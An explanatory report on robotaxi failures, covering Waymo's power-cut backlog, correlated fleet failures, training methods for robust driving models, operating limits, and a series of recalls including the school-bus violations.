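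Koopman told reporters that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. In Newsday (2025), he calls the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and argues that the company should have suspended service as soon as the problems began. His explanation fits Waymo's account of the backlog. But the software determined when the cars requested help and where they waited for it, so their design also contributed.

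Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. A company spokesperson said in Fortune (2025) that most active trips had finished before the cars parked or went back. Waymo then announced a fleet-wide update that, according to Smart Cities Dive, gives the cars more context about regional power cuts. In the calculation above, that context would remove most of the reason for asking, but it would help less in a different kind of emergency that made many cars uncertain at once.

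At a city hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption and said the surge in requests had also delayed its answers to the hotline that police and firefighters use, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Officials and the company agreed that moving disabled cars depended too heavily on first responders. Remote assistance can therefore pass work to the police and fire service when they are busiest.

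### Why identical cars fail together

Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes, as the repeated entries into closed lanes suggest, and this makes remote assistance hard to staff. If each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute, and the cars fail independently, about ten need help at a time. More than 20 need help in less than 0.2% of minutes, so 20 agents would nearly always be enough. But if every car has the same weakness, and the condition that triggers it is present throughout the city in 1% of minutes, all 1,000 cars need help at once in those minutes and none does the rest of the time, although the average is still ten.

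Real fleets lie somewhere in between. If N cars each need help with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number needing help is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

If each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of needing help, a correlation of only 0.01 between cars raises the standard deviation of the number needing help from 3.1 to 10.4. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this, because each car's chance stays at 1%.

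A power cut also slows human drivers, but a hesitant driver can follow another through a junction, whereas robotaxis that have all stopped can trap each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points to images from the power cut of robotaxis blocking one another. Staff may have to free a particular car first, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately.

The harm caused by stopping therefore depends on what the rest of the fleet is doing. One stopped car may delay a few people, but a hundred at neighbouring junctions can close a district to ambulances. A car that uses only data about its own surroundings will underestimate this harm.

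An operator can also recognise trouble sooner by counting requests for help across its fleet, because similar cars tend to struggle in the same conditions. Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance roughly once every 200 miles in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, 600 cars averaging 10 mph would make about five requests in ten minutes. Fifty would almost never occur by chance, so they would indicate a shared problem even though any one request could be routine. The operator could then tell cars that had not yet reached a dark traffic signal to park while traffic around them was still moving.

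## Which training methods make driving models less brittle?

A car that recognises trouble and parks avoids a crash, but it still hasn't coped with the conditions. Better training could familiarise the model with more conditions, or make its performance depend less on how familiar they are.

### More data and larger models

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, measured what Waymo gains from scale alone. They trained 84 models to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The models had between 0.9 million and 118 million adjustable numbers and learned from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. For each of seven computing budgets, the researchers found the best balance between a larger model and more data. They then fitted a curve to the prediction loss L as the budget C grew:

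L(C) = a × C^b + L∞, with b below zero

More computing power shrinks the first term but can't lower the floor, L∞. With ten times the computing power, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and used about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same computing power. The researchers suggest that driving models need so much data relative to their size partly because some kinds of driving are uncommon.

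Models with lower prediction loss also drove better. Each model controlled a car in 30-second simulated scenes, where some of the other road users reacted to it. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as the training budget grew, again levelling off towards a minimum. This is good evidence that scale improves driving in general, because the models differed in little else. Baniodeh and colleagues acknowledge that the range of budgets was too narrow to establish an exact scaling law for closed-loop driving.

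The results are much weaker evidence about rare events, because the researchers chose varied and interesting test scenes but reported one failure count for all of them. Suppose a model's error rate on ordinary scenes falls from 1% to 0.1%, but it still fails on every flooded road, and 1 scene in 10,000 has a flood. Its average error falls from 1.01% to 0.11%, which looks like steady progress. The definition of failure also suits floods poorly, because a car that stopped at water the human had driven through would have failed the scene.

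The models also had limited inputs. They received the positions and movements of road users, the lines of the road and the states of traffic lights, but no camera images and no data on standing water or cones. Even with more computing power, a model can't learn to react to something missing from its inputs. Baniodeh and colleagues think these basic inputs may be one cause of the floor, along with limited data and overlapping training examples.

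The content of training data can matter as much as the amount. Mallak and Maalouf report that increasing the number of training drives from 5 to 14 raised their model's success in unfamiliar conditions by 11.8 percentage points, but the 5 drives took place in spring and the 14 in summer. When both sets of drives came from summer, success rose from 52.4% to 57.2%, a gain of about 4.8 points. A model trained on a single autumn drive reached 51.5%.

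Varied training data helped more in the cases where models performed worst. One of the models, trained only on rural summer drives in daylight, succeeded 60.6% of the time in a city. Adding rural night drives raised its city success rate to 70.1%, while its success rate in the original conditions fell from 100% to 98.3%. For a company with a fixed budget, an extra hour of driving on an unfamiliar kind of road is probably worth more than an extra hour on a kind it has already covered extensively.

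### Altered images and damaged sensors

Engineers can also add variety through augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing training examples and keeps the correct responses unchanged. If the same junction appears in rain, at dusk and with odd colours, and the right path is the same each time, the model gains little by relying on the colours. Domain randomisation varies the appearance of scenes even more widely, so that real conditions look like one more variation of the training scenes.

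Wang and colleagues found that training planners on some of navdream's artificial styles helped them handle more than changes in appearance. It raised the three planners' scores by 1.4 to 5.0 points on NAVSIM's hardest test set, which includes synthetic scenes and traffic that reacts to the car. One planner did slightly worse on ordinary images after this training.

Augmentation works only for changes that don't affect the correct response, or that affect it in a way the engineers know. Adding snow to a picture of an open lane teaches the model to ignore snow, but not how to respond when cones close the lane, because that scene needs a different path as well as a different picture.

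The same method can prepare a model for faulty sensors, as it did for VG-SAF, which gives less weight to damaged regions of the sensor data. Tao and colleagues also tested VG-SAF on simple masks that did not copy any of the training faults. With about half of both sensors' data damaged, the typical error in the planned path was about 0.3 metres, compared with 1.3 metres when they switched the weighting off. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the weighting, because the model had trained with it on.

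VG-SAF's estimates of damage were also less sensitive to a shift in the camera's colours, which raised them by only about 10%. Most kinds of damage raised them to at least three times their normal level. The experiment doesn't show whether the colour shift was harmless. When a sensor's signal was lost completely, the model could no longer identify which regions were reliable, so the researchers suggest adding a separate check on whether the sensor is working.

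### Generated worlds

A simulator can change the scene itself, not only how it looks. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator called the Waymo World Model. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos to generate interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and traffic, or change the car's actions and see what happens.

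Older simulators rebuild a recorded drive, and their images start to look wrong when the car leaves the recorded route. A generative model can fill in views that no camera recorded. Engineers could therefore let a simulated car drift out of its lane and collect the kind of recovery examples that DAgger needs, without endangering anyone.

Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a suburban street under floodwater with furniture floating in it. The company gives no figures for how much the simulator has improved its cars' driving. It describes the simulations as both preparation and a stricter safety test, while Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes them as scenarios for training the driving technology. About ten weeks after the announcement, one of Waymo's cars drove into the flood in San Antonio. The incident shows that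 Waymo's ability to simulate floods did not ensure that its cars would stop at them. It doesn't show that the simulator is useless, because Waymo has not said whether it had used simulated floods to train or test that car's software.

Such a simulator can, in one sense, produce events that its makers did not foresee. If engineers can vary 20 features of a scene, each with 10 settings, there are 10²⁰ possible combinations, and nobody has thought about most of them. A program could search these for scenes in which the car fails. This is useful because many dangerous events are new combinations of ordinary things, like the construction worker holding a stop sign. A model trained on general video may also add details that nobody requested.

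It is harder to simulate a kind of event that nobody has foreseen. Someone had to think of the elephant and type it in, and an automatic search covers only the features that someone chose to vary. Waymo's simulator can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with both camera and lidar data. Such videos may be the better source of unforeseen events because they show what other drivers encountered rather than what engineers imagined, but they are limited to events that someone filmed.

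In Koopman's heavy-tailed example, there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, and a car meets one every million miles. If simulation taught the car to handle 10,000 kinds, it would still meet one it couldn't handle every 1.11 million miles. To double the distance between such surprises, simulation would have to teach it to handle 50,000 kinds. A simulator can easily generate 50,000 scenes, but only those that resemble something on the road count towards that total.

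The simulation must also get the physical consequences of driving right. A video model can learn what a flooded street looks like without learning how deep the water is or when it will carry a car away. If the simulated car drives safely through water that would float a real one, training rewards the driving model for entering dangerous floodwater.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rare condition has little influence on the result. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss in whichever group of examples is doing worst. If L_g is the average loss in group g, the training objective is

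minimise over all models: max(L₁, L₂, …, L_G)

During training, the software gives each group a weight and keeps raising the weights of groups with high losses, so their examples count for more.

Suppose one model errs on 0.1% of dry scenes and 2% of rainy ones, and another errs on 0.3% and 1%. With rain in 5% of scenes, the first has the lower average error, 0.195% compared with 0.335%, so ordinary training selects it. Group DRO selects the second because its error on rainy scenes, the worst group for both models, is lower. In a city where 40% of scenes are rainy, the second model is also better on average, with an error of 0.58% compared with 0.86%. Importance weighting would also select the second model for that city, but unlike group DRO, it would require engineers to know how often it rained there.

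Group DRO needs labelled groups. If nobody has labelled flooded roads as a separate group, their losses are averaged with those from other rain examples. Large networks cause another problem because they can fit every training example almost perfectly. The loss is then close to zero in all groups, and the method has nothing to correct. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues showed in 2019 that group DRO needed unusually strong regularisation, meaning limits that stop a network from memorising its examples. With these limits, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on their image and language tasks.

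### Training for stable relations

Invariant risk minimisation looks for cues whose relation to the right answer is the same everywhere. It needs data from several places or conditions, and adds a penalty to the loss R_e in each one:

sum over all conditions e of: R_e + λ × (dR_e/dw)², at w = 1

Here w is a number that multiplies the model's output, making the model more or less confident. If the slope dR_e/dw is zero, changing the model's confidence would not reduce its loss in that condition. λ determines how heavily training penalises nonzero slopes.

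In Colored MNIST, the penalty discourages predictions based on colour, because a digit's colour matched its label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. The ideal log-odds for a prediction from colour are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first set and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second. No single level of confidence suits both, so the penalty can't reach zero for these predictions. Shape matched the label 75% of the time in both sets, so the ideal log-odds are 1.10 in each and the same level of confidence suits both.

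According to Arjovsky and colleagues, the method got 66.9% of the test labels right, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training and 73.0% for a network given no colour information. This is a large gain, but it depends on the training sets differing in how often colour matches the label. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both sets, the relationship would have looked perfectly stable.

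Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed invariant risk minimisation, soon compared such methods in their 2020 paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their benchmark, DomainBed, uses seven collections of images, each drawn from several sources. With the same networks and equally careful tuning, no method beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. Much of the difficulty lies in choosing settings such as λ. Without data from the new conditions, engineers have to choose them by performance in the old ones, which can favour a model that relies on spurious cues.

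Researchers have since found it easier to beat ordinary training on these tests, but mostly with other kinds of methods. In 2021, Junbum Cha and colleagues did so by averaging a network's weights over many steps of training. Larger pretrained models have also raised scores. Neither approach requires listing the groups or identifying the stable cues in advance, so both are easier to use for driving.

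### Adaptation during use

A model can also go on learning after it leaves the factory. Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to the conditions it meets, without labels. Fang and colleagues developed a version that adjusts perception and planning together. For each new frame, the software does the following:

1. It measures how uncertain the model's detections are.
2. It recalculates the plan from the previous frame and compares the position that plan predicted for the car with the car's actual position.
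3. It proposes a small change to the model that should reduce both the uncertainty and the position error. On average, only 0.11% of the model's numbers can change.
4. It keeps each of these numbers within 0.005 of a running average of its past values.
5. It accepts the change only if the recalculated plan comes closer to the actual position. Otherwise, it restores the old numbers.

This takes about 20 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre processor. In tests on recorded drives with heavy noise added to the camera images, adaptation recovered 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30% of the increase in predicted collisions, averaged over six models. The average recovery in path accuracy drops to 25% without one model that had lost only 2 cm of accuracy and regained nearly all of it. With simulated fog, the average for all six was 58%.

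A model trained only in Boston planned less accurate paths in Singapore, where people drive on the left. Adaptation closed 10% to 36% of the gap in accuracy, depending on the district.

The main risk is that a model adapts towards its own mistake. The method measures uncertainty as entropy, which for a probability q is

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that the shape ahead is a shadow and not a person. Raising that probability to 90% reduces the entropy from 0.67 to 0.33, so an adjustment that lowers entropy pushes the model towards "shadow" whether or not that is right. The added confidence could also stop an alarm that relies on the model's uncertainty from going off.

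Comparing the plan with the car's actual movement is meant to prevent this. It works well on recorded drives, partly because a human was driving, so the car's position shows what a good driver did. When the model is in control, the car goes roughly where the model planned, so the planned and actual positions will tend to agree even if the plan was bad. The check is therefore likely to be weaker when the model is driving, which is when it matters most.

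The experiments confirm that the safeguards are necessary. Without the last two steps, adaptation made one model's path errors worse in one part of the drives, by an amount equal to 27.5% of the lost accuracy. With the safeguards, adaptation recovered 25.8% of the lost accuracy in the same part. Removing only the acceptance test made predicted collisions slightly more common than with no adaptation. When the estimates of the car's position and heading were off by around 4 metres and 10 degrees, adaptation no longer improved the path, though it still reduced predicted collisions.

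Fang and colleagues also let five models control a car on ten Bench2Drive routes with noisy camera images. The table gives the driving scores.

| | Clear images | Noisy images | Noisy images with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 56.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 45.3 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 59.3 |
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 74.2 |

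All five models improved, by an average of 5.7 points, or about a quarter of the average loss. But three of them completed no more routes successfully than before, and where the researchers tried several versions of the method, they reported the one with the best score. The results are encouraging for a method that needs no labels, but ten routes are too few to show how often it would make a car's driving worse.

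Letting each car adjust its own software would also create a problem for fleet operators, because the version on the road would no longer be exactly the one engineers tested, and two cars may respond differently to the same closed lane. An operator could avoid this by resetting the changes after each trip, much as the researchers did after each recorded scene, but the car would then have to adapt again on every trip.

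### Pretrained image features

Driving data consist mostly of road scenes. Models such as DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 were trained on huge collections of general images, in some cases with captions. Engineers can use such a model to turn camera images into features, freeze its weights and train only a small driving model on those features. Because its weights are frozen, the image model can't learn new spurious cues from the driving data, although the small model can still learn to rely on the wrong features.

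Mallak and Maalouf tested driving models in closed loop in the VISTA simulator. Every model was the same kind of transformer, trained on the same number of rural summer drives.

| Image features | Success in unfamiliar conditions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No pretrained features | 57.2% | 17 ms |
| DINO | 84.0% | about 40 ms |
| CLIP | 86.4% | about 67 ms |
| BLIP-2 | 88.5% | 2,355 ms |

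This gain is far larger than that from nearly tripling the number of summer drives. When three conditions changed at once, the models with pretrained features succeeded at least 85% of the time, compared with 49% without them. Giving the model 16 frames instead of one reduced success from 57.2% to 49.2%. The copycat problem could explain this drop, though the study did not test for it.

BLIP-2 is too slow to use in this form, because a car at 30 mph travels more than 30 metres in the time BLIP-2 needs for one decision. DINO and CLIP are fast enough for ten decisions a second on the researchers' hardware. Pretrained models also still had difficulty with a new kind of road. The 60.6% success rate in the city came from a model that used BLIP-2.

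Wang and colleagues found a similar limit. Frozen features from DINOv3 almost eliminated the drop in the planners' performance when appearance changed. But on NAVSIM's hardest test set, the features were clearly better than augmentation for only one of three planners.

| | Ordinary training | Training with altered images | Frozen DINOv3 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 25.2 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.1 | 29.5 | 33.1 |
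| GTRS-Dense | 45.4 | 46.8 | 46.7 |

Freezing the features slightly lowers a planner's score in familiar conditions. On NAVSIM's standard test of 12,146 scenes, a planner whose image model had adjusted to the driving data scored 86.8, and one with frozen features scored 86.4. Choosing between them by this test would therefore mean choosing the less robust planner.

### Driving models that reason in language

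Image features can help a model recognise a cone, but the model must also infer what the cone means. Some developers therefore build driving models on vision-language models, which are trained on text as well as images. In principle, such a model can use what people have written about roadworks, floods and police officers, even if its driving data contain few examples of them.

Nvidia described the first version of its Alpamayo driving model in October 2025 and released it openly in January 2026. The model writes a short explanation of the scene, such as that cones have closed the lane ahead, and then produces a path. Nvidia trained it on explanations that link each driving decision to its causes, then used reinforcement learning to reward good explanations and paths that match them. Rewarding matching paths is important because a model can write a sensible explanation and then drive in a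 way unrelated to it.

Nvidia reports that its reasoning model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. It also had fewer close encounters with other road users in closed-loop simulation. These are Nvidia's own results, and outperforming a weaker version of the same model doesn't show how the system compares with a robotaxi that uses lidar and maps.

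Knowledge of language doesn't protect a model from poor images. SimLingo, which is also built on a vision-language model, had the highest score of the five models in the Bench2Drive test both with and without noise, but the noise still lowered its score by 20 points. If the model misreads what is in front of the car, it will reason from a false description.

### Is scale enough?

Researchers broadly agree that more data and larger models help. They disagree about whether these will eventually be enough to handle rare events too, or whether a driving system also needs an explicit model of causes or of how the world will respond to its actions.

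Companies that train large models on data from large fleets make the strongest case for scale. Tesla and Wayve build their systems around end-to-end learning, which Wayve argues makes it easier to adapt to new cities. Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo call scale "a key lever" for better driving and report that closed-loop failures fell as computing power grew. This is better evidence than a company's claims about its own product, but it concerns average performance. Waymo does not rely on scale alone, since its cars also have a separate validation layer and its engineers deliberately generate rare scenes.

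Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues instead that machines need an internal world model to predict the results of possible actions. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. No driving model learns from so little driving. But the teenager has already spent more than 15 years learning how objects and people behave, which LeCun says gave them a world model. A supporter of scale could call the same experience pretraining. The results with frozen image features fit both descriptions, because those features came from large-scale training on things other than driving.

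Koopman's heavy-tail argument doesn't depend on how people learn. It is a good reason not to trust a falling average, but it is weaker if larger models generalise from one kind of surprise to many, as supporters of scaling expect.

The evidence for explicit causal models is weaker. The dashboard light and Colored MNIST examples show convincingly that a model can learn the wrong relation and that more data of the same kind won't correct it. But both are small demonstrations, and DomainBed showed how hard it is to turn the idea into a method that works on ordinary images.

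World models are harder to judge because the two camps increasingly use the same methods. Baniodeh and colleagues note that predicting how several road users will move together is already a simple form of world modelling, and their models did it better with scale. Planners with larger world models have mixed results. Fang and colleagues tested planners by adding noise to NAVSIM's images. DriveVLA-W0, whose training includes predicting future camera images, lost only 1 of its 87 points. WoTE, which uses a world model to evaluate possible paths, lost 10 of its 90 points, about as much as DiffusionDrive, which has no world model. The planners differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of a world model.

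A more decisive experiment would remove one kind of event, such as flooded roads, from all the driving data and train models of increasing size on the rest. If larger models stopped at floods more often, that would be strong evidence that scale can help models handle events missing from their training data. If they improved only on ordinary roads, developers would need something besides scale. Waymo's scaling study included a wide enough range of model sizes for this test, but it varied the amount of driving data and did not exclude any kind of event.

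## Do operating limits and software patches prevent repeat failures?

Retraining a model may not fix a particular fault, and an operator with thousands of cars on the road often needs to act sooner. It can narrow the operational design domain (ODD) to keep the cars out of conditions in which they fail, or patch the software after each failure. Waymo has done both several times, and its recall reports give some evidence of how well these measures worked.

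### Weather and map limits

Waymo's interim remedy after the San Antonio flood was an operating limit based on weather and maps. An operator can build such a limit by marking the stretches of road that tend to flood, following the rainfall forecast, and routing its cars around those stretches when the expected rain passes a threshold. This limit doesn't depend on the car recognising water.

Operating limits can fail because a road can flood before the operator blocks it. Suppose a road floods without warning and the operator takes 20 minutes to find out and block it. If one of its cars uses the road every ten minutes, about two cars reach the water first. With a fleet five times as large, about ten do. A growing operator therefore has to update its limits faster to keep the number of exposed cars the same. Lowering the rainfall threshold helps with floods that follow forecast rain, but it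 also suspends service on many days when no road floods.

An operating limit can also be too narrow. Waymo reported to NHTSA that its limit applied to faster roads, so the limit may not have covered the Atlanta street where a car stopped in deep water a month later.

Limits by type of road are more dependable because a road's type doesn't change with the weather. In spring 2026, Waymo replaced its first freeway restrictions with better information about closures, and the seven Bay Area entries followed. In November it stopped freeway rides altogether. A complete stop doesn't depend on up-to-date information, but it leaves Waymo unable to offer freeway rides.

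### The school-bus recall

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. Waymo had also designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In 2025 these two aims came into conflict, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains:

1. Waymo released software on 20 August with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. It reached most of the fleet in mid-September.
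2. A car with this software stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus.
3. Using the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car moved off to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The features for moving out of a bus's way predated the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. Engineers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work.

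An improvement in one part of a system can cause a regression in another. Suppose a car moves off when it estimates a probability above 30% that it is blocking a bus. Next to a stopped school bus, the old prediction method gives 10% and the new one gives 40%. The new method may still be better overall, perhaps because it recognises sooner when a city bus is about to pull out. But engineers chose the 30% threshold to suit the old method. A test of the predictions alone would show an improvement, and a test of the threshold with the old predictions would show no fault. Engineers would find the problem only by testing the whole system at a stopped school bus. (These numbers are invented, and Waymo's report doesn't say whether its predictions became more accurate.)

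The first event that Waymo traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front, close to children getting off, and past its stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the investigation that the agency opened on 17 October in response to a media report of the Atlanta incident.

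Waymo's engineers found the fault that month while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to issue a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule, and all affected cars had it by 17 November. With the new software, the cars no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. Waymo linked the fault to 12 police citations but no collisions.

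The August release may not explain every case. Atlanta's public schools had reported six violations since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), which suggests at least one happened before the release. Waymo's reference to "increased rates" of these events also implies that its cars had sometimes passed stopped school buses before August.

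### Violations after the patch

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had by then counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five of them came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Such a limit doesn't depend on forecasts or on the cars recognizing buses. Waymo evidently didn't adopt it in full, because one of its cars passed an Austin school bus at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026.

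*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account of that incident. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Waymo's hotfix had changed how the software ranked two aims, so it could not prevent a failure caused by a person's wrong answer. Human drivers also passed the bus, in five other vehicles, but a single stop is little evidence of how often either kind of driver does this.

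Another violation followed on 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports one more on 25 March. In November, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

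The patch probably reduced the problem without eliminating it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, and NHTSA opened its query about 51 weeks after the patch. If there had been 12 violations in those nine weeks and 13 in the 51 weeks that followed, most would have come after the patch, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about 80%. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Summer school closures and unrecorded violations could partly explain that, although the bus in the January incident carried cameras to record violations.

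### Eight recalls

Waymo filed at least eight recalls between February 2024 and November 2026. Some press reports give lower counts because they predate the later filings. BGR called the school-bus recall the fourth, and The Next Web reported the sixth in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Both counts were right at the time, but two more recalls followed in November.

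The first recall concerned two Waymo cars that hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. The truck was being towed backwards at an angle, and the software predicted its movement wrongly, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). The second followed a collision with a wooden utility pole, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). The software had given the pole a low "damage score", and the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the road. The third concerned 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers over two years, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

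Both November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Details of the incidents behind them come from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which is less reliable than the filings.

| Recall | Trigger | Fault | Remedy | Known recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24E-013, February 2024 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup | Wrong prediction of its movement | Software | None |
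| 24E-049, June 2024 | Car hit a utility pole in an alley | Low damage score; missing edge on map | Software and map | None |
| 25E-034, May 2025 | 16 collisions with chains and gates | Poor detection or response | Software | None after the rollout |
| 25E084, December 2025 | Cars passed stopped school buses | Gave priority to clearing the way | Software | Violations until at least March 2026 |
| 26E026, May 2026 | Car entered a flood | Slowed but did not stop | Interim weather and map limits | Car stopped in deep water, May 2026 |
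| 26E035, June 2026 | 13 entries into closed ramps or lanes | Missed the closure or put other hazards first | Software and better data on closures | 11 closed-lane incidents, October and November 2026 |
| 26E086, November 2026 | Those 11 incidents | Car may enter a closed lane and keep driving | No freeway trips until a fix is ready | Too early to tell |
| 26E087, November 2026 | Collision at a junction where police were directing traffic | Car moved off after losing sight of the officer | Software | Too early to tell |

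The lack of a second accident with a towed pickup is weak evidence that the patch worked, because Waymo considered that arrangement of vehicles exceptionally rare. The evidence is stronger for the patch for chains and gates. Cars had hit them 16 times, and the report, filed almost five months after the update reached the whole fleet, lists no later collision.

The failures that recurred involved school buses, floods and roadworks. Each of these covers many different situations, so a patch for one can leave others uncorrected. The failure involving the officer at the junction is similar. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car followed the officer's directions until something blocked its view. The car could therefore recognise a hand signal, but it didn't treat the instruction as still in force once the officer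 was out of sight.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation. It sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers shrink area 2, the known hazardous scenarios, by improving the design or restricting where the system operates. They shrink area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, by searching for them in simulation, on test tracks and on the road. Each one they find moves to area 2. The standard doesn't require either area to be empty, but the remaining risk has to meet a criterion that the developer sets and justifies.

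Before the August release, encounters with stopped school buses were, for most purposes, in area 1. The new prediction method made some of them hazardous without anyone at Waymo knowing, which moved them to area 3. They moved to area 2 when engineers found them in October. An update can therefore create unknown hazards in situations the company has already tested.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Because it can't list unknown hazards, it needs an estimate of how often new ones will appear, evidence that the car limits the harm when it meets one, and a process for finding and correcting them quickly. It also has to show that evidence from older software still applies to the current version.

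The last requirement is hard to meet with road miles alone. If hazardous surprises occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of meeting none in n miles is exp(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn = 3, so after n miles without a surprise, a company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. To show that surprises occur less than once in 10 million miles, it needs 30 million miles without one. Waymo's fleet drove about 2 million miles a week in October 2025, so this would have taken 15 weeks, but the company began replacing the August release after 11 weeks.

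A company that updates its software this often has to argue that most of its old evidence still applies to the new version. It can support this by rerunning a large library of recorded and simulated scenes on every release, but that only covers hazards already in the library.

The California DMV now requires a structured safety case, 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can deploy ordinary driverless cars. By the same formula, 50,000 miles without a hazardous surprise would only show that such surprises happen less than once every 17,000 miles or so. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from the rest of the safety case.

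### Koopman's criticism of quick fixes

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman says the June 2026 recall was the third time one of Waymo's quick fixes had failed. He argues that with school buses, floods and roadworks, Waymo said a fix had dealt with the problem and kept operating, but more incidents followed. He concludes that temporary operating restrictions are hard to get right because nobody can track every hazard in real time. He thinks Waymo should have paused to investigate after one of its cars first entered a closed ramp, on 11 April, instead of waiting until it had happened five more times.

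Koopman also objects that each recall came only after prominent news coverage and several earlier incidents, though he notes that the order of events doesn't prove a cause. This objection fits the roadworks recall, but the flood report describes a single event, and Waymo's board decided on a recall four days later. Waymo had also finished patching the school-bus fault before it filed the recall for it.

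Events since June have strengthened his main point. After the Bay Area entries, Waymo halted freeway driving for about five weeks, filed a recall and began updating its software before resuming. Its cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn, so haste alone may not explain the failures.

Koopman asks whether the failed fixes are a side effect of moving to end-to-end learning. The suspicion is reasonable, because training one large network can change its behaviour in situations the engineers didn't mean to affect. But the one regression that Waymo has explained came from a conflict between predictions and a priority rule, which could also happen in a system with hand-written modules.

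On the day the June recall became news, Waymo said it had "identified an area of improvement" and voluntarily restricted freeway driving, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). In November it told Engadget that recalls were "standard steps" in refining its technology as it expands. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that the company also supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time. Waymo is right that a recall can be a sign of a working safety process, but that doesn't explain why the same kinds of failure came back or how the company decides that a fix is good enough to resume service.

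### California's targeted restrictions

Until April 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a driverless car company's permit. In August 2023, when cars from General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise were blocking emergency vehicles, the agency had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

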